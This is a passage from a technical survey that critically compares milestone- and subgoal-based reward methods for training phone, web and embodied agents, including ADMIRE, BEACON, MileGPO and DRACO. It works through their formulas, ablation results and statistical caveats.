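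Checkpoints take much less work per task when they can be reused across many tasks. For opening cabinet doors, the human-written reward that Mu and colleagues used for comparison in *DrS* had more than 100 lines of code and 20 adjustable numbers, and took its designers over a month. The two stage tests in *DrS* took seven lines and apply to every door of that kind.

Researchers have also tried to reuse the labels on recordings. *SARM* (2025), a robot reward method, needs people to define subtasks and mark them in the recordings for each new task. *SARM2* (2026) replaces those subtasks with actions that recur across tasks, such as pouring and pulling, and learns them from 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks. For computer use, *ANCHOR* (2026) starts from a few human recordings and has an agent pursue new objectives from points along them. Because the objectives are new, these runs should expand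 the range of tasks covered more than the range of routes through each task.

### From robot arms to language agents

The large gains in the robot experiments probably won't carry over to most language agents. STDR's agents started with no skills and scored at or near zero when trained with an outcome reward. Language agents start from trained models that already solve some tasks, as Wang and colleagues' phone agent did before further training. The robot results are more relevant to tasks that a language agent almost never solves, such as Hou and colleagues' hard software tasks.

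Some ways of finding key states transfer from robotics to software more easily than others. *MaMiC* needs a distance that shrinks as the task progresses, which a phone menu doesn't provide. Dividing a recording into stages should transfer more easily, since a model can do the same with screenshots or text. But software restricts the order of steps less than physics does, so stages from a single recording are more likely to include optional steps on a phone than on a robot.

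The rules for comparing a run with several recordings need no physical measurements, and *ProgRM* already uses one such rule on phones. Koprulu and colleagues' potential would be harder to transfer because it depends on an estimate of how many steps separate two states. Their robot learned this estimate from extensive practice at moving the puck short distances. A phone agent would need similar practice at moving between screens, probably in each app.

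## Experiments that compare human and automatically updated milestones

Success rates from separate studies can't show which source of milestones works best, because the agents, tasks and rewards all differ. In the closest thing to a direct test, Zheng and colleagues trained the same phone agents, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on ADMIRE's milestones and on fixed lists, including some written by people.

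### How ADMIRE writes and revises a list

ADMIRE starts training without any milestones. In each round, the program draws four tasks, and the agent attempts each one eight times, with at most 20 steps per attempt. If any attempt succeeds, GPT-4o writes that task's milestone list from the action descriptions and screenshots of one successful attempt. It replaces details such as names and dates with placeholders, so the same list works for every version of the task.

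When the agent succeeds at the same task again, GPT-4o compares the new run with the existing list. It keeps the list unless the new run is clearly more minimal, precise or effective. The program revises the list before it scores the current runs, so a shortcut can earn milestone rewards in the round when the agent discovers it.

This rule gives GPT-4o no reason to switch between routes of equal length, so the list will probably keep describing the one the agent found first.

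### What each step earns

When an action's description is similar enough to the next milestone to count as a hit, the step's milestone score *r* is that similarity, which is always above 0.75. On other steps, *r* is 0. Because the detector uses descriptions and not screens, it may count a tap on "delete" as a hit even if the tap missed the button.

The milestone reward *M* for a step depends on how the run ended. If the agent reached *k* of the *K* milestones, then:

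in a successful run, *M* = *r*
in a failed run, *M* = *k*/*K* + 0.5*r*

The total reward for the step is:

outcome (1 or 0) + 0.3 × 0.99^epoch × *M* − 0.5 if the action is badly formed

Suppose a failed run early in training reached three of four milestones, each with a similarity of 0.8. Its ordinary steps earn about 0.23, and the steps that hit a milestone earn about 0.35. In a successful run, ordinary steps earn 1 and similar milestone hits earn 1.24. A well-formed step in a failed run can earn at most 0.45, so it always earns less than one in a successful run. However, the published pseudocode keeps the last milestone eligible after the agent reaches it. Unless the actual code prevents this, a failed run could push *k* above *K* by repeating the final action.

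Of the changes Zheng and colleagues made to the reward, removing the *k*/*K* term from failed runs lowered performance the most. Adding the term to successful runs also lowered performance.

The shrinking weight is meant to make milestones count for less relative to the outcome, but it can do so only in groups that contain both successes and failures. ADMIRE computes each step's advantage by comparing it with all the steps in the group. If every run succeeds, the weight cancels out, as the size of any other bonus does under GRPO.

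For example, two six-step runs of the note task might both succeed, one by scrolling and the other by searching, and be scored against a list that describes scrolling. The scrolling run would hit four milestones and the searching run only the first. With a similarity of 0.8 for each hit, the average advantage would be +0.51 for the scrolling run's steps and −0.51 for the searching run's, whether the weight is 0.3 or 0.03. Training would discourage searching until GPT-4o revised the list. The advantage is the same at both weights, which may partly explain why removing the decay did no harm. Zheng and colleagues instead attribute this to adaptive milestones staying aligned with the policy.

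### A lead of three tasks

The agents trained on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. Zheng and colleagues also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 short tasks in a single simulated app, which they did not use for training. The table also gives the AndroidWorld scores as numbers of tasks.

| Agent | Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None (before training) | 18.1% (21 tasks) | 52.1% |
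| 3B | Outcome only | 26.7% (31) | 55.6% |
| 3B | Fixed human milestones | 28.4% (33) | 55.6% |
| 3B | Fixed milestones from the 7B agent's training | 27.6% (32) | 54.4% |
| 3B | Adaptive milestones | 31.0% (36) | 57.6% |
| 7B | None (before training) | 32.8% (38) | 57.6% |
| 7B | Outcome only | 39.7% (46) | 51.1% |
| 7B | Fixed human milestones | 41.4% (48) | 63.0% |
| 7B | Adaptive milestones | 44.0% (51) | 61.1% |

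On AndroidWorld, agents with adaptive milestones completed three more tasks than agents with human milestones at each model size. On MobileMiniWob++, the 3B agent completed about two more tasks with adaptive milestones than with human ones, and the 7B agent completed about two fewer. Over all four comparisons, agents completed about 196 of 416 tasks with adaptive milestones and about 190 with human milestones.

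The AndroidWorld scores all match whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each agent attempted each task once. If so, a lead of three tasks is too small to rule out chance. Even if the two agents' results differed on only three tasks, and the adaptive agent succeeded on all three, a split that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time. Their results probably differed on more tasks, which would make the evidence weaker. Zheng and colleagues report statistical significance for ADMIRE's comparisons with outcome and step-by-step rewards, but not for its comparison with human lists.

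The paper's own figures also vary by more than three tasks. It breaks the 7B results down by difficulty, and the percentages imply 63 easy, 32 medium and 21 hard tasks. ADMIRE's solved tasks add up to 51 across the three levels, which matches its overall result. For the agent trained with only an outcome reward, they add up to 42, but the overall result is 46, so the two totals may come from different runs. On the hard tasks, where milestones should help most, ADMIRE solved four, the agent with only an outcome reward solved two, and the model before training solved three.

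The reward settings matter about as much as the source. Raising the initial milestone weight from 0.3 to 0.45 took the 7B agent's MobileMiniWob++ score from 61.1% to 63.3%, just above the score with human lists. The results therefore suggest that automatically updated milestones work about as well as human ones, which is useful if they are cheaper, but they don't show that updating makes an agent better.

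The most striking difference in the table is between agents trained with and without milestones. On MobileMiniWob++, training the 7B agent with only an outcome reward made it worse, while training it with either kind of milestone made it better. The agent trained with human milestones completed about 11 more tasks than the one trained with only an outcome reward.

All of these agents are weak by the standards of late 2026. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of phone agents, lists larger models that score between 64% and 77% on AndroidWorld. A stronger agent would succeed sooner and produce more varied runs for GPT-4o to work from, but it would need milestones less.

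### Authorship, updating and borrowed lists

The comparison with human lists changes both who writes the milestones and whether they change during training. The annotators received the same instructions as GPT-4o, so the instructions shouldn't explain the result. But Zheng and colleagues didn't test human lists that people revised during training, or GPT-4o lists frozen after an agent's first success. Without those two tests, it's unclear how much of any advantage comes from updating.

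GPT-4o wrote and revised the borrowed lists while the 7B agent trained, and the 3B agent then used the final versions unchanged. The human lists were also fixed throughout the 3B agent's training. The borrowed and human lists led to almost the same AndroidWorld result, 32 tasks against 33, which is limited evidence that it matters little who wrote them. Letting GPT-4o keep revising the lists from the 3B agent's own runs raised the score to 36.

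Milestone lists borrowed from a larger model raised the 3B agent's average score across the two benchmarks by 5.9 points from its level before training, while the outcome reward alone raised it by 6.1 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the 5.9-point gain that milestones transfer from a larger model to a smaller one. The borrowed lists evidently did no serious damage, but there is no sign that they helped. One possible reason is that a larger model's best route contains steps that a smaller one can't perform reliably.

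### Fewer hits on a fixed list

Zheng and colleagues counted how often the agent hit each milestone on the note-deletion task throughout training. With the fixed list, the agent mostly hit the first two milestones, and hits on the later ones dropped sharply. With the adaptive list, it still hit all four late in training.

They explain that the policy moved away from the fixed route, so the later milestones stopped matching what the agent did. ADMIRE's strict order would make this worse, since one unmatched milestone blocks all the later ones. But the hit counts would look the same if the agent kept getting stuck halfway through, so they aren't enough to tell which happened.

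If their explanation is right, the fixed list became less useful as guidance but didn't stop the agent from exploring. The agent found another way to delete the note, even though that way earned fewer milestone rewards. This is one task out of 116, so it illustrates how a list can become outdated but doesn't show how often that happens.

### Waiting for the first success

Human milestone lists can cover every task from the first round of training. With ADMIRE, 83.8% of tasks had a list after 100 epochs and 89.7% after 200. About 7% still had none at the end because the agent never completed those tasks.

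The wait for a task's first list can be long. If the agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time, eight attempts have a 7.7% chance of at least one success. If the program draws the 116 tasks evenly, four at a time, each task comes up once every 29 rounds. The first list would take about 375 rounds on average, unless practice on other tasks made the agent better at this one. Until then, the agent learns almost nothing from the task. MileGPO also infers milestones from the agent's own runs and similarly depends on useful ones.

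One remedy would be to start with human lists and let GPT-4o revise them after each success. Training would have milestones from the beginning, and the lists could still improve.

### Quality and cost

Human experts rated ADMIRE's final milestone lists on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.42, and 87.7% of the lists received a 4 or a 5. Fewer than 5% received a 1, mostly because GPT-4o had invented parts of the interface when the instruction was ambiguous. The experts considered whether the described elements existed, the order made sense and the steps were at a suitable level of detail. They did not consider whether a list allowed for other valid routes, so a list that described only one route could still receive a 5.

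ADMIRE adds little time to training. An epoch took 188 seconds on average, compared with 167 for the outcome reward, a difference of about 53 minutes over 150 epochs. Having GPT-4o judge every step took 388 seconds per epoch, which adds more than nine hours over the same 150 epochs. Judging every step takes longer because it requires more calls. A round can contain 640 steps to judge, while ADMIRE needs at most one milestone list per task, or four per round.

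Zheng and colleagues call human annotation labour-intensive but don't report how many hours the annotators worked. If each list took ten minutes, 116 lists would take about 19 hours. That is manageable for one benchmark, so the time saved by automation matters mainly when training uses thousands of tasks.

### Valid routes in a different order

ADMIRE counts milestones in a strict order, so a run that does the same things in another order loses credit. Suppose the milestones for adding a contact are to open the app, start a new contact, enter the name, enter the number and save. If an agent enters the number before the name, the detector doesn't count the number, because it checks only for the next milestone, which is the name. Once it has counted the name, it checks for the number, which the agent has already entered, so it never counts the number or the save. The run scores three out of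 five, although the agent did everything on the list.

Updating doesn't solve this problem. Entering the number first is no more minimal or effective than entering the name first, so GPT-4o would have no reason to revise the list. If it did, runs that enter the name first would lose credit instead. Checkpoints that can be met in any order avoid the problem, as does the graph of requirements that Chen and colleagues use in DARS.

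*StainFlow* (2026), which uses ADMIRE's lists as a baseline for its own phone-agent reward, also criticises a single chain of milestones as subjective. Its version of ADMIRE gives a reward of 1 for each milestone hit and 0 for every other step. It omits the *k*/*K* term, the part of the reward that mattered most in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

ADMIRE also improved results on tasks that don't involve phones. With GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached 78.1% in ALFWorld, compared with 75.8% for the outcome reward, and completed 57.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 50.0%. The ALFWorld gains were larger with two other training algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. None of these experiments included human-written milestone lists.

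### Fixed and updated criteria on AppWorld

Other studies change the source or the updating while keeping most of the training the same, though none repeats ADMIRE's comparison with human lists. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, trained a 27-billion-parameter agent on 90 AppWorld tasks without an outcome reward. GPT-5.4 instead checks each run against a list of criteria, and the reward is:

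(criteria passed − criteria failed) ÷ (criteria passed + criteria failed)

Some criteria are milestones, and others are general rules, such as not exposing passwords. In the fixed version, GPT-5.4 writes 21 criteria before training, based on 720 runs by the untrained agent. In the updated version, GPT-5.4 writes new criteria for each task at every training step, based on the instruction and the agent's latest runs. The program then drops any criterion that every run passed.

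Gandhi and colleagues tested both versions with and without step credit, which concentrates the reward or penalty on the steps that GPT-5.4 cites in its verdicts.

| Test set | Step credit | Fixed criteria | Updated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 168 tasks | No | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| Standard, 168 tasks | Yes | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Harder, 417 tasks | No | 60.5% | 59.3% |
| Harder, 417 tasks | Yes | 59.4% | 61.5% |

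Updating helped in three of the four comparisons. The largest gain, 3.4 points, equals about six tasks. Each score averages nine tests, so it is steadier than a single pass through AndroidWorld. When Gandhi and colleagues tested the untrained model three times on the standard set, its scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. But they trained each version only once, so the gaps may partly reflect chance variation in training.

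Within about 25 of the 100 training steps, the agent was passing roughly 95% of the fixed criteria, so GRPO had little difference between runs to reinforce. A fixed list of milestones could also stop being informative if every run began to complete it.

But the fixed criteria were also much more general, because all 90 tasks shared them. In the updated version, 84.4% of the criteria each applied to only one task. For a task about accepting payment requests from friends and coworkers, one criterion was to approve all the eligible requests and no others. A fixed list with that much detail for each task might have done just as well, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of updating from the benefit of being specific.

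### Changing who writes the subgoals

*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) varied who wrote the subgoals but kept the lists fixed. Its agent has only 11 million parameters and crafts items in TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft. A language model was given 50 demonstrations and wrote a program that divides any demonstration into subgoals. Agents trained with these subgoals succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 58% for subgoals from a human-designed rule and 28% for an agent without subgoals. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, having subgoals affected success far more than who wrote them.

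The human-designed subgoals were stricter than the model's. In a demonstration of crafting a trapdoor, the model's subgoals were one log, six planks (the exact number the recipe uses) and one trapdoor. The human-designed rule copied the inventory after each crafting step, so it required eight planks, then two trapdoors with two planks left over. The model's version looks more like a list of landmarks, although Lu and colleagues consider it harder to interpret. Both versions came from the same demonstrations, and the part of the agent that proposes subgoals could adjust them during later training, which may have reduced the difference.

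More accurate subgoals don't always train a better agent. In *Words as Beacons*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024) compared ideal subgoals with those of three language models in small grid worlds. To avoid calling the models in every episode, they measured how often each model was wrong and had a program imitate its mistakes. In one large maze, the subgoals that named objects were right 96% of the time for the best model and 76% for the worst, yet agents learned fastest with the worst model's subgoals. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that its mistakes sometimes placed a subgoal closer than the correct one, and that the small rewards for reaching it sped up learning.

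The form of the subgoal also mattered. In the same maze, agents struggled to learn even from ideal subgoals if the subgoals gave only a direction and distance, because walls blocked the way. Across the six environments, the subgoal's form generally had more effect than the choice of language model.

A revised reward can also fail to help. In another set of small control tasks, Wang and colleagues compared rewards that a language model wrote once with rewards it revised after seeing training results. When agents had to cross a room with lava, revision raised success from 38.2% to 54.4%, but agents with no added reward reached 64.4%. In a maze with obstacles, agents succeeded 7.4% of the time with the original reward, 6.6% with the revised one, and 0.5% with no added reward. The model also received different guidance for the two versions, so revision may not account for all of the difference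 between them.

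## Experiments that remove or scramble the milestones

In the previous comparisons, having milestones usually mattered more than who wrote them, but those comparisons didn't show how poor milestones can be before they stop helping. Wang and colleagues tested this with BEACON, their method for training agents with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They deleted half of the milestones in one test and placed the milestones at random points in another, keeping the rest of the method the same.

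### Milestones that the environment defines

BEACON's milestones are state changes that the environment reports, so individual runs don't need labeling. But someone has to write the rules for detecting milestones, such as the text patterns that show an ALFWorld agent has picked up an object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that writing these rules takes knowledge of the environment.

People also wrote the subgoals built into ScienceWorld. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) gave each of the 30 task types in *ScienceWorld* a few required goals that hold for any method. For melting, these include turning the substance from a solid into a liquid. To make rewards less sparse, they added 2 to 15 optional subgoals per task, such as turning on the stove or warming the substance by 10°C. These optional subgoals nudge agents towards standard solutions.

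An agent can also melt ice without the stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the kitchen counter. BEACON's signal presumably includes the optional subgoals, and if so, some of its milestones describe a particular route, just as a human annotator's might. The labour per task is much lower, though, because at most 450 optional subgoals are shared across 7,200 task variations.

### How BEACON divides a run

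The program cuts each run into segments, ending one at every milestone. Actions in a completed segment earn the milestone reward, less the 5% discount per step, and actions after the last milestone earn nothing. The program then compares each reward with an average:

segment advantage = reward for the step − average reward per step in this segment, over the runs that completed it

total advantage = GRPO's advantage for the whole run + segment advantage

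Suppose two runs fail at an ALFWorld task that requires heating a potato and putting it on a counter. The fast run picks up the potato at step 3, and the slow run at step 6. If a milestone is worth 1, the average reward per step is 0.95 in the fast run and 0.88 in the slow one, so the program subtracts 0.92 from every reward.

| Steps before the pick-up | Run | Reward | Segment advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
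| 5 | Slow | 0.77 | −0.14 |
| 4 | Slow | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| 3 | Slow | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| 2 | Both | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| 1 | Both | 0.95 | +0.03 |
| 0 (the pick-up) | Both | 1.00 | +0.08 |

An agent trained with GRPO alone would learn nothing from this pair. With BEACON, the agent becomes more likely to pick up the potato when it is within reach, and less likely to repeat the early moves of the slow search. The formula does not account for how the agent searched, so two searches of equal length earn the same credit.

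It also means that a run earns no extra credit overall for reaching a milestone the other run misses. Suppose the fast run goes on to heat the potato at step 6, and the slow run never does. The program then compares the fast run's rewards for that segment (0.90, 0.95 and 1) only with their own average, so the advantages add up to zero. The formula only moves credit towards the steps right before the milestone.

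This should make BEACON penalize a successful run less than ADMIRE does when the run skips a milestone. For example, two runs might both succeed in six steps, with finishing counted as a milestone, but only one reaches another milestone, at step 3. BEACON numbers milestones in the order each run reaches them, so it compares the first run's three steps to the extra milestone with the other run's six steps to the finish. The average segment advantage is about +0.02 for the run with the extra milestone and −0.03 for the other. In the similar example for ADMIRE, the averages were +0.51 and −0.51.

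### Runs that get part of the way

Partly successful runs are common. When Wang and colleagues trained an agent in ALFWorld with GRPO, 39% to 47% of its runs reached at least one milestone and then failed, while fewer than 27% succeeded.

GRPO penalises the good actions in these runs whenever another run in the group succeeds. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues looked at actions that the agent repeated in the same situation across several runs. At the peak, more than 40% of them had a positive advantage in one run and a negative one in another. Some disagreement is normal, since the same action can precede both success and failure, but opposite signals partly cancel and slow learning.

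At the start of training, nearly all of GRPO's advantages were close to zero, compared with about 45% of BEACON's. After 150 rounds, the shares were about 55% for GRPO and 10% for BEACON. Wang and colleagues also report that BEACON raised the share of useful runs from 23.7% to 82.0%. Useful runs seem to be those that earned any reward, and a better agent produces more of those anyway. The gap at the start of training is stronger evidence, because the agents were still equally weak.

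### Half the milestones, or random ones

The main tests used the 1.5-billion-parameter agent.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| BEACON, all milestones | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| BEACON, half of the milestones dropped | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| BEACON, five random points in each run | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| GRPO, no milestones | 72.8% | 56.8% |

Milestones at random points were barely better than no milestones, so dividing runs into segments and rewarding every segment isn't enough. This comparison comes closest to the test missing for MiRA, where any frequent reward might have produced the benefit.

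Wang and colleagues trained each version once and evaluated it on 128 tasks. BEACON's ALFWorld scores correspond to 117 successes with all milestones, 106 with half of them and 95 with random points. The gap between all milestones and random points is too large to attribute to the choice of test tasks, while the gap between all and half is borderline. Neither comparison accounts for chance differences between training runs.

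The GRPO scores probably come from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (2025), the paper that introduced GiGPO, since they match its scores for every type of ALFWorld task. That paper averaged three runs, whose ALFWorld scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the 1.4-point lead of random points over GRPO is too small to mean much.

In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% decay, so that every action in a completed segment earned the same reward. Each reward then equals the average, so every segment advantage is zero and the published formula reduces to GRPO. The agent scored 71.8% in ALFWorld, close to GRPO's 72.8%, but 64.1% in WebShop, where GRPO scored 56.8%. Either the code differs from the formula, or scores can differ by about seven points between two experiments with the same method.

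Dropping milestones probably does limited damage because a later milestone can still give credit to earlier actions. If the detector misses the fast run's pick-up at step 3 but registers the heating at step 6, the first action still earns 0.77 instead of 0.90. The credit disappears only when the detector misses the last milestone the run reached. Wang and colleagues conclude that BEACON tolerates imperfect detection. If the program drops different milestones in different runs, as the term "dropout" suggests, the test resembles using a detector that misses half the events. A list that always lacks the same half could be worse, because the agent would never get credit for completing those stages.

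The random points are a weak baseline because they can fall anywhere, so the program may compare one run's search for a potato with another run's walk to the microwave. A planner or an annotator would make subtler mistakes, such as adding an unnecessary step or describing only one route. The 17-point gap between real milestones and random points is therefore probably much larger than the gap between two sensible lists of milestones.

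### When milestones are the only guide

Wang and colleagues also removed the whole-run comparison, leaving only the segment advantages. The success rate fell to 23.4% in ALFWorld but only to 67.9% in WebShop.

Their explanation for ALFWorld is that the agent learned actions that achieve milestones but lead to failure later. Every successful run of the potato task includes picking up a potato, so the pick-up is a landmark, but many failed runs include it too. Rewarding only landmarks avoids penalizing alternative routes, but it doesn't ensure that the agent finishes. BEACON's segment advantages make this problem worse, because runs that never reach a milestone don't enter the comparison for it. Unless finishing is a milestone, the remaining reward doesn't depend on whether the agent completed the task.

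In WebShop, the milestones are page changes that lead towards the right product, so an agent that reaches them all has little left to do. The agent trained on milestones alone did better than GRPO, which used only the outcome and scored 56.8%.

The whole-run comparison is one way to bring in the outcome. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents without it and without milestones. Its method, HGPO, compares steps taken from the same state in different runs, and each step's reward is the discounted final outcome. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached 94.9% in ALFWorld, and adding the whole-run comparison lowered this to 91.3%. However, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* reports a substantial drop when the comparison is removed from GiGPO, which also passes the outcome back to each step. ALFWorld agents can therefore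 do well without the whole-run comparison if the outcome still affects the credit for each step, but some methods do worse without it.

### The comparison with imitation

Wang and colleagues tested whether BEACON's agent was only learning to copy a standard solution. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate oracle runs, which are recorded solutions to ALFWorld tasks. The model trained this way succeeded on 43% of tasks, compared with 91.4% for BEACON. The researchers conclude that BEACON's agent discovered better strategies than those in the oracle runs.

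The result doesn't establish that. The 43% is the imitator's success rate, and the oracle runs presumably all succeeded. An imitator that makes one mistake can reach a situation that isn't in the recordings, whereas reinforcement learning lets an agent practise recovering from its own mistakes. GRPO reached 72.8% without milestones, so more than half of the gap between imitation and BEACON could come from practice alone.

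Imitators can also fail for reasons unrelated to the route. In ScienceWorld, Wang, Jansen and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on solutions from hand-coded oracles. It scored 0.08 out of 1 and often produced invalid actions, while a reinforcement learning agent with 1.5 million parameters scored 0.17. An imitator with 770 million parameters also scored 0.17, so the larger model's weak result wasn't inherent to imitation.

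A success rate can't show which route an agent took. BEACON's agent might follow the same steps as the oracle on every task and carry them out more reliably. Finding out would require comparing its successful runs with the oracle's. ScienceWorld would suit this better than ALFWorld, where many tasks fix the order of the main steps. For example, ScienceWorld's oracles boil water on the stove, so a trained agent that built a campfire to boil it would have found a different route.

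### When the past still matters

BEACON judges each segment separately, on the assumption that the past stops mattering once the agent reaches a milestone:

P(rest of the run | milestone state, earlier segments) ≈ P(rest of the run | milestone state)

In the potato task, this means an agent holding the potato is equally likely to finish the task no matter how it found the potato. Wang and colleagues note that the assumption can fail when the agent has limited time or carries limited resources from one segment to the next. Their ALFWorld runs were limited to 30 steps. An agent that picks up the potato at step 5 has 25 steps left to heat it and put it down, while one that picks it up at step 25 has only 5.

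What the agent has seen can matter too. Suppose the task is to put two pillows on a sofa. One agent walks straight to the first pillow and picks it up. Another searches several rooms and sees the second pillow before picking up the first. Both reach the same milestone, but only the slower agent has seen where the second pillow is. BEACON's segment advantage favours the faster agent. Only the whole-run comparison can correct this, if the slower agent is more likely to finish.

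Even so, BEACON did well on tasks of this kind, scoring 92.9% on ALFWorld tasks with two objects, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. Wang and colleagues also give these scores for "long" tasks, as evidence that milestones help more when tasks take longer. The evidence is thin, because 92.9% most likely represents 13 successes in 14 tasks.

He and colleagues measured the effect of the past more directly and found that comparing steps from the same current state gives biased advantages when the agent's memory of earlier steps differs. But few steps have an exact match for both state and history. In ALFWorld, nearly all steps shared their current state with another step, but only 19% also shared the previous four states. Their method, HGPO, therefore combines several comparisons and gives more weight to those with a longer shared history. Without the history matching, success in ALFWorld fell from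 94.9% to 91.1% when the agent remembered four steps, and from 92.8% to 90.9% when it remembered two. These comparisons involve all kinds of states, and the past may matter less at milestones.

Memory also affects how much milestones seem to add. GiGPO, which doesn't use milestones, scored 86.1% in Wang and colleagues' ALFWorld comparison. In He and colleagues' experiments, it scored 90.2% when the agent remembered two steps and 93.3% when it remembered four. The second score is higher than BEACON's 91.4%, but He and colleagues allowed runs of 50 steps instead of 30, so the scores don't show which method is better. They do show that a small agent can score above 90% on ALFWorld without milestones. The case for milestones is stronger in ScienceWorld, where BEACON succeeded on 45.3% of tasks and GiGPO on 25.8%.

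## Experiments in which the agent supplies its own milestones

An agent can supply its own milestones in two ways. A program can compute them from the agent's runs, as ADMIRE does with GPT-4o's help, or the agent can state a goal and earn a reward for reaching it. The second method gives the agent an incentive to choose easy goals. Computed milestones avoid this problem, but they depend on which runs succeeded.

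### Merging runs into a graph

*MileGPO* extends an earlier method called GraphGPO. An agent with 1.5 billion parameters attempts each task eight times, and a program merges the eight runs into a graph. Identical observations become a single state, and each action becomes a link from one state to the next. GraphGPO then counts the steps, *d*, on the shortest path from each state to the successful end of the task. It rewards an action according to the state it leads to:

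reward = 10 × 0.2ᵈ

GraphGPO gives a reward of 10 to an action that finishes the task and 2 to an action that leads to a state one step from the end. It compares each reward only with those for other actions taken from the same state. It therefore favours the shortest successful route in the graph, whether or not an annotator would have chosen it.

Comparing distance from success often fails to rank two actions taken from the same state. Early in training, 54.4% of such pairs in ALFWorld and 72.7% in WebShop led to states equally far from success.

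MileGPO uses milestones to break these ties. Any state that a successful run visited, other than the final one, is a candidate. Its score is:

score = excess success rate + share of successful runs + 0.25 × connectivity

The excess success rate is the success rate of the runs that visited the state, minus the success rate of the whole group, or zero if the difference is negative. The share is the fraction of successful runs that visited the state. Connectivity is the number of links into and out of the state, relative to the number for the best-connected candidate.

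Every successful run visits the starting state, so it has a share of 1, as a landmark would, even though it is no sign of progress. The program also treats each distinct observation as a separate state. "Holding the potato" may be a landmark, but it can be true in several rooms, so its share may be split between several states.

### A rare route in a group of eight

Suppose four of eight runs of the note task succeed. Four runs scroll to the note, and three of them succeed. One run searches for it and succeeds. The other three open the wrong folder and fail. The table ignores connectivity and compares the state just after scrolling with the state just after searching.

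| | After scrolling | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that visited the state | 4 | 1 |
| Successful runs among them | 3 | 1 |
| Excess success rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Share of successful runs | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Initial score | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Score after two further checks | 2.12 | 2.04 |

Scrolling initially ranks above searching because it is more common. Searching would rank higher only if the excess success rate had more than twice the weight of the share.

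The last row adds two checks on the action that led to each state. One measures whether the action brought the run closer to success. The other compares the success rate of runs that took this action with that of runs that did something else from the same state. Each check gives a value from 0 to 1, and the program updates the score as follows:

new score = initial score × (1 + progress value + comparison value)

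If both states are equally far from the end, and no other part of the graph has larger differences, scrolling has values of 0.83 and 0.29, and searching has values of 1 and 0.71. The checks remove almost all of the advantage scrolling gained from being common.

However, the searching score depends on a single run. If that run had tapped the wrong button at the last step, the search state would have had no milestone score. MileGPO also looks for traps, which are states that appear only in failed runs, and penalises moves towards them at a quarter of the weight it gives to milestones. If searching works half the time, two runs that search will both fail a quarter of the time, and if those were the only runs that searched, MileGPO would mark the search state as a trap.

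ADMIRE keeps one list of milestones per task and reuses it in later rounds, whereas MileGPO finds new milestones in every group of runs. MileGPO's milestones therefore cover every route that succeeded in the group, but some routes get more weight than others. A route that no run tried has no milestones, but MileGPO doesn't compare that route with anything either. If every run fails, MileGPO finds no milestones and can only penalise states that the runs kept returning to.

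### Milestones that made the agent worse

The researchers removed parts of MileGPO to see what each contributed. The ALFWorld column gives success on 134 unfamiliar tasks.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by initial score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO, with both checks | 94.6% | 78.6% |

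Weighting milestones equally lowered success slightly below the baseline without milestones. A state's presence in a successful run is apparently weak evidence that it is worth rewarding. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, the methods scored between 95% and 97%, which left little room for differences.

The full method's lead over GraphGPO is about four ALFWorld tasks. The researchers trained each version once and tested it three times, so chance differences in training could account for some of that lead. The GraphGPO scores above also come from their own reproduction. GraphGPO's published WebShop score is 78.7%, almost the same as MileGPO's.

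People still have to choose MileGPO's settings. The researchers gave the milestone correction five times as much influence in WebShop as in ALFWorld. In ALFWorld they discarded candidates that failed the local checks, while in WebShop they halved the scores of those that few successful runs had visited.

They also replayed stored WebShop runs and found 569 pairs of actions, one from a successful run and one from a failed run, that GraphGPO had scored equally. Milestones with equal weights ranked the action from the successful run higher in 17.0% of the pairs, and weighted milestones did so in 26.5%.

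Even these corrections may reward the wrong action. In the researchers' main example, the task is to buy a green, extra-small youth shirt for less than $40. One run searches for shirts under $40 and succeeds, while another searches for shirts between $40 and $50 and fails. The weighted milestones favour the first search, which the researchers describe as credit for keeping to the price limit. But both searches found the same $16.99 shirt. The failed run chose the colour and size, then bought the shirt without selecting "youth", which seems to be why it failed. If so, the milestones penalised the search for a mistake the agent made later.

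### Rules that redistribute credit

TASPO, the method in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), also learns from the agent's successful runs. It changes only how the credit for a run's outcome is divided among the run's actions, and it doesn't reward milestones.

After the agent has attempted a task eight times, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the successful runs and extracts rules, such as what must be true before an action will work. Its prompt calls for valid alternative paths and includes the instruction "Do not turn one trajectory into a single mandatory plan." Each rule must include a quoted action and a quoted observation that support it. The model then checks which rules apply to what happened in each run, excluding any rule supported only by that run.

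Next, a program calculates how likely the policy was to take each of its actions, with and without the rules in its prompt. If the rules make an action more likely, the program treats the action as better supported. It then multiplies the run's GRPO advantage by a weight for each action:

weight = 1 + 0.2 × (*q* − average *q* in the run)

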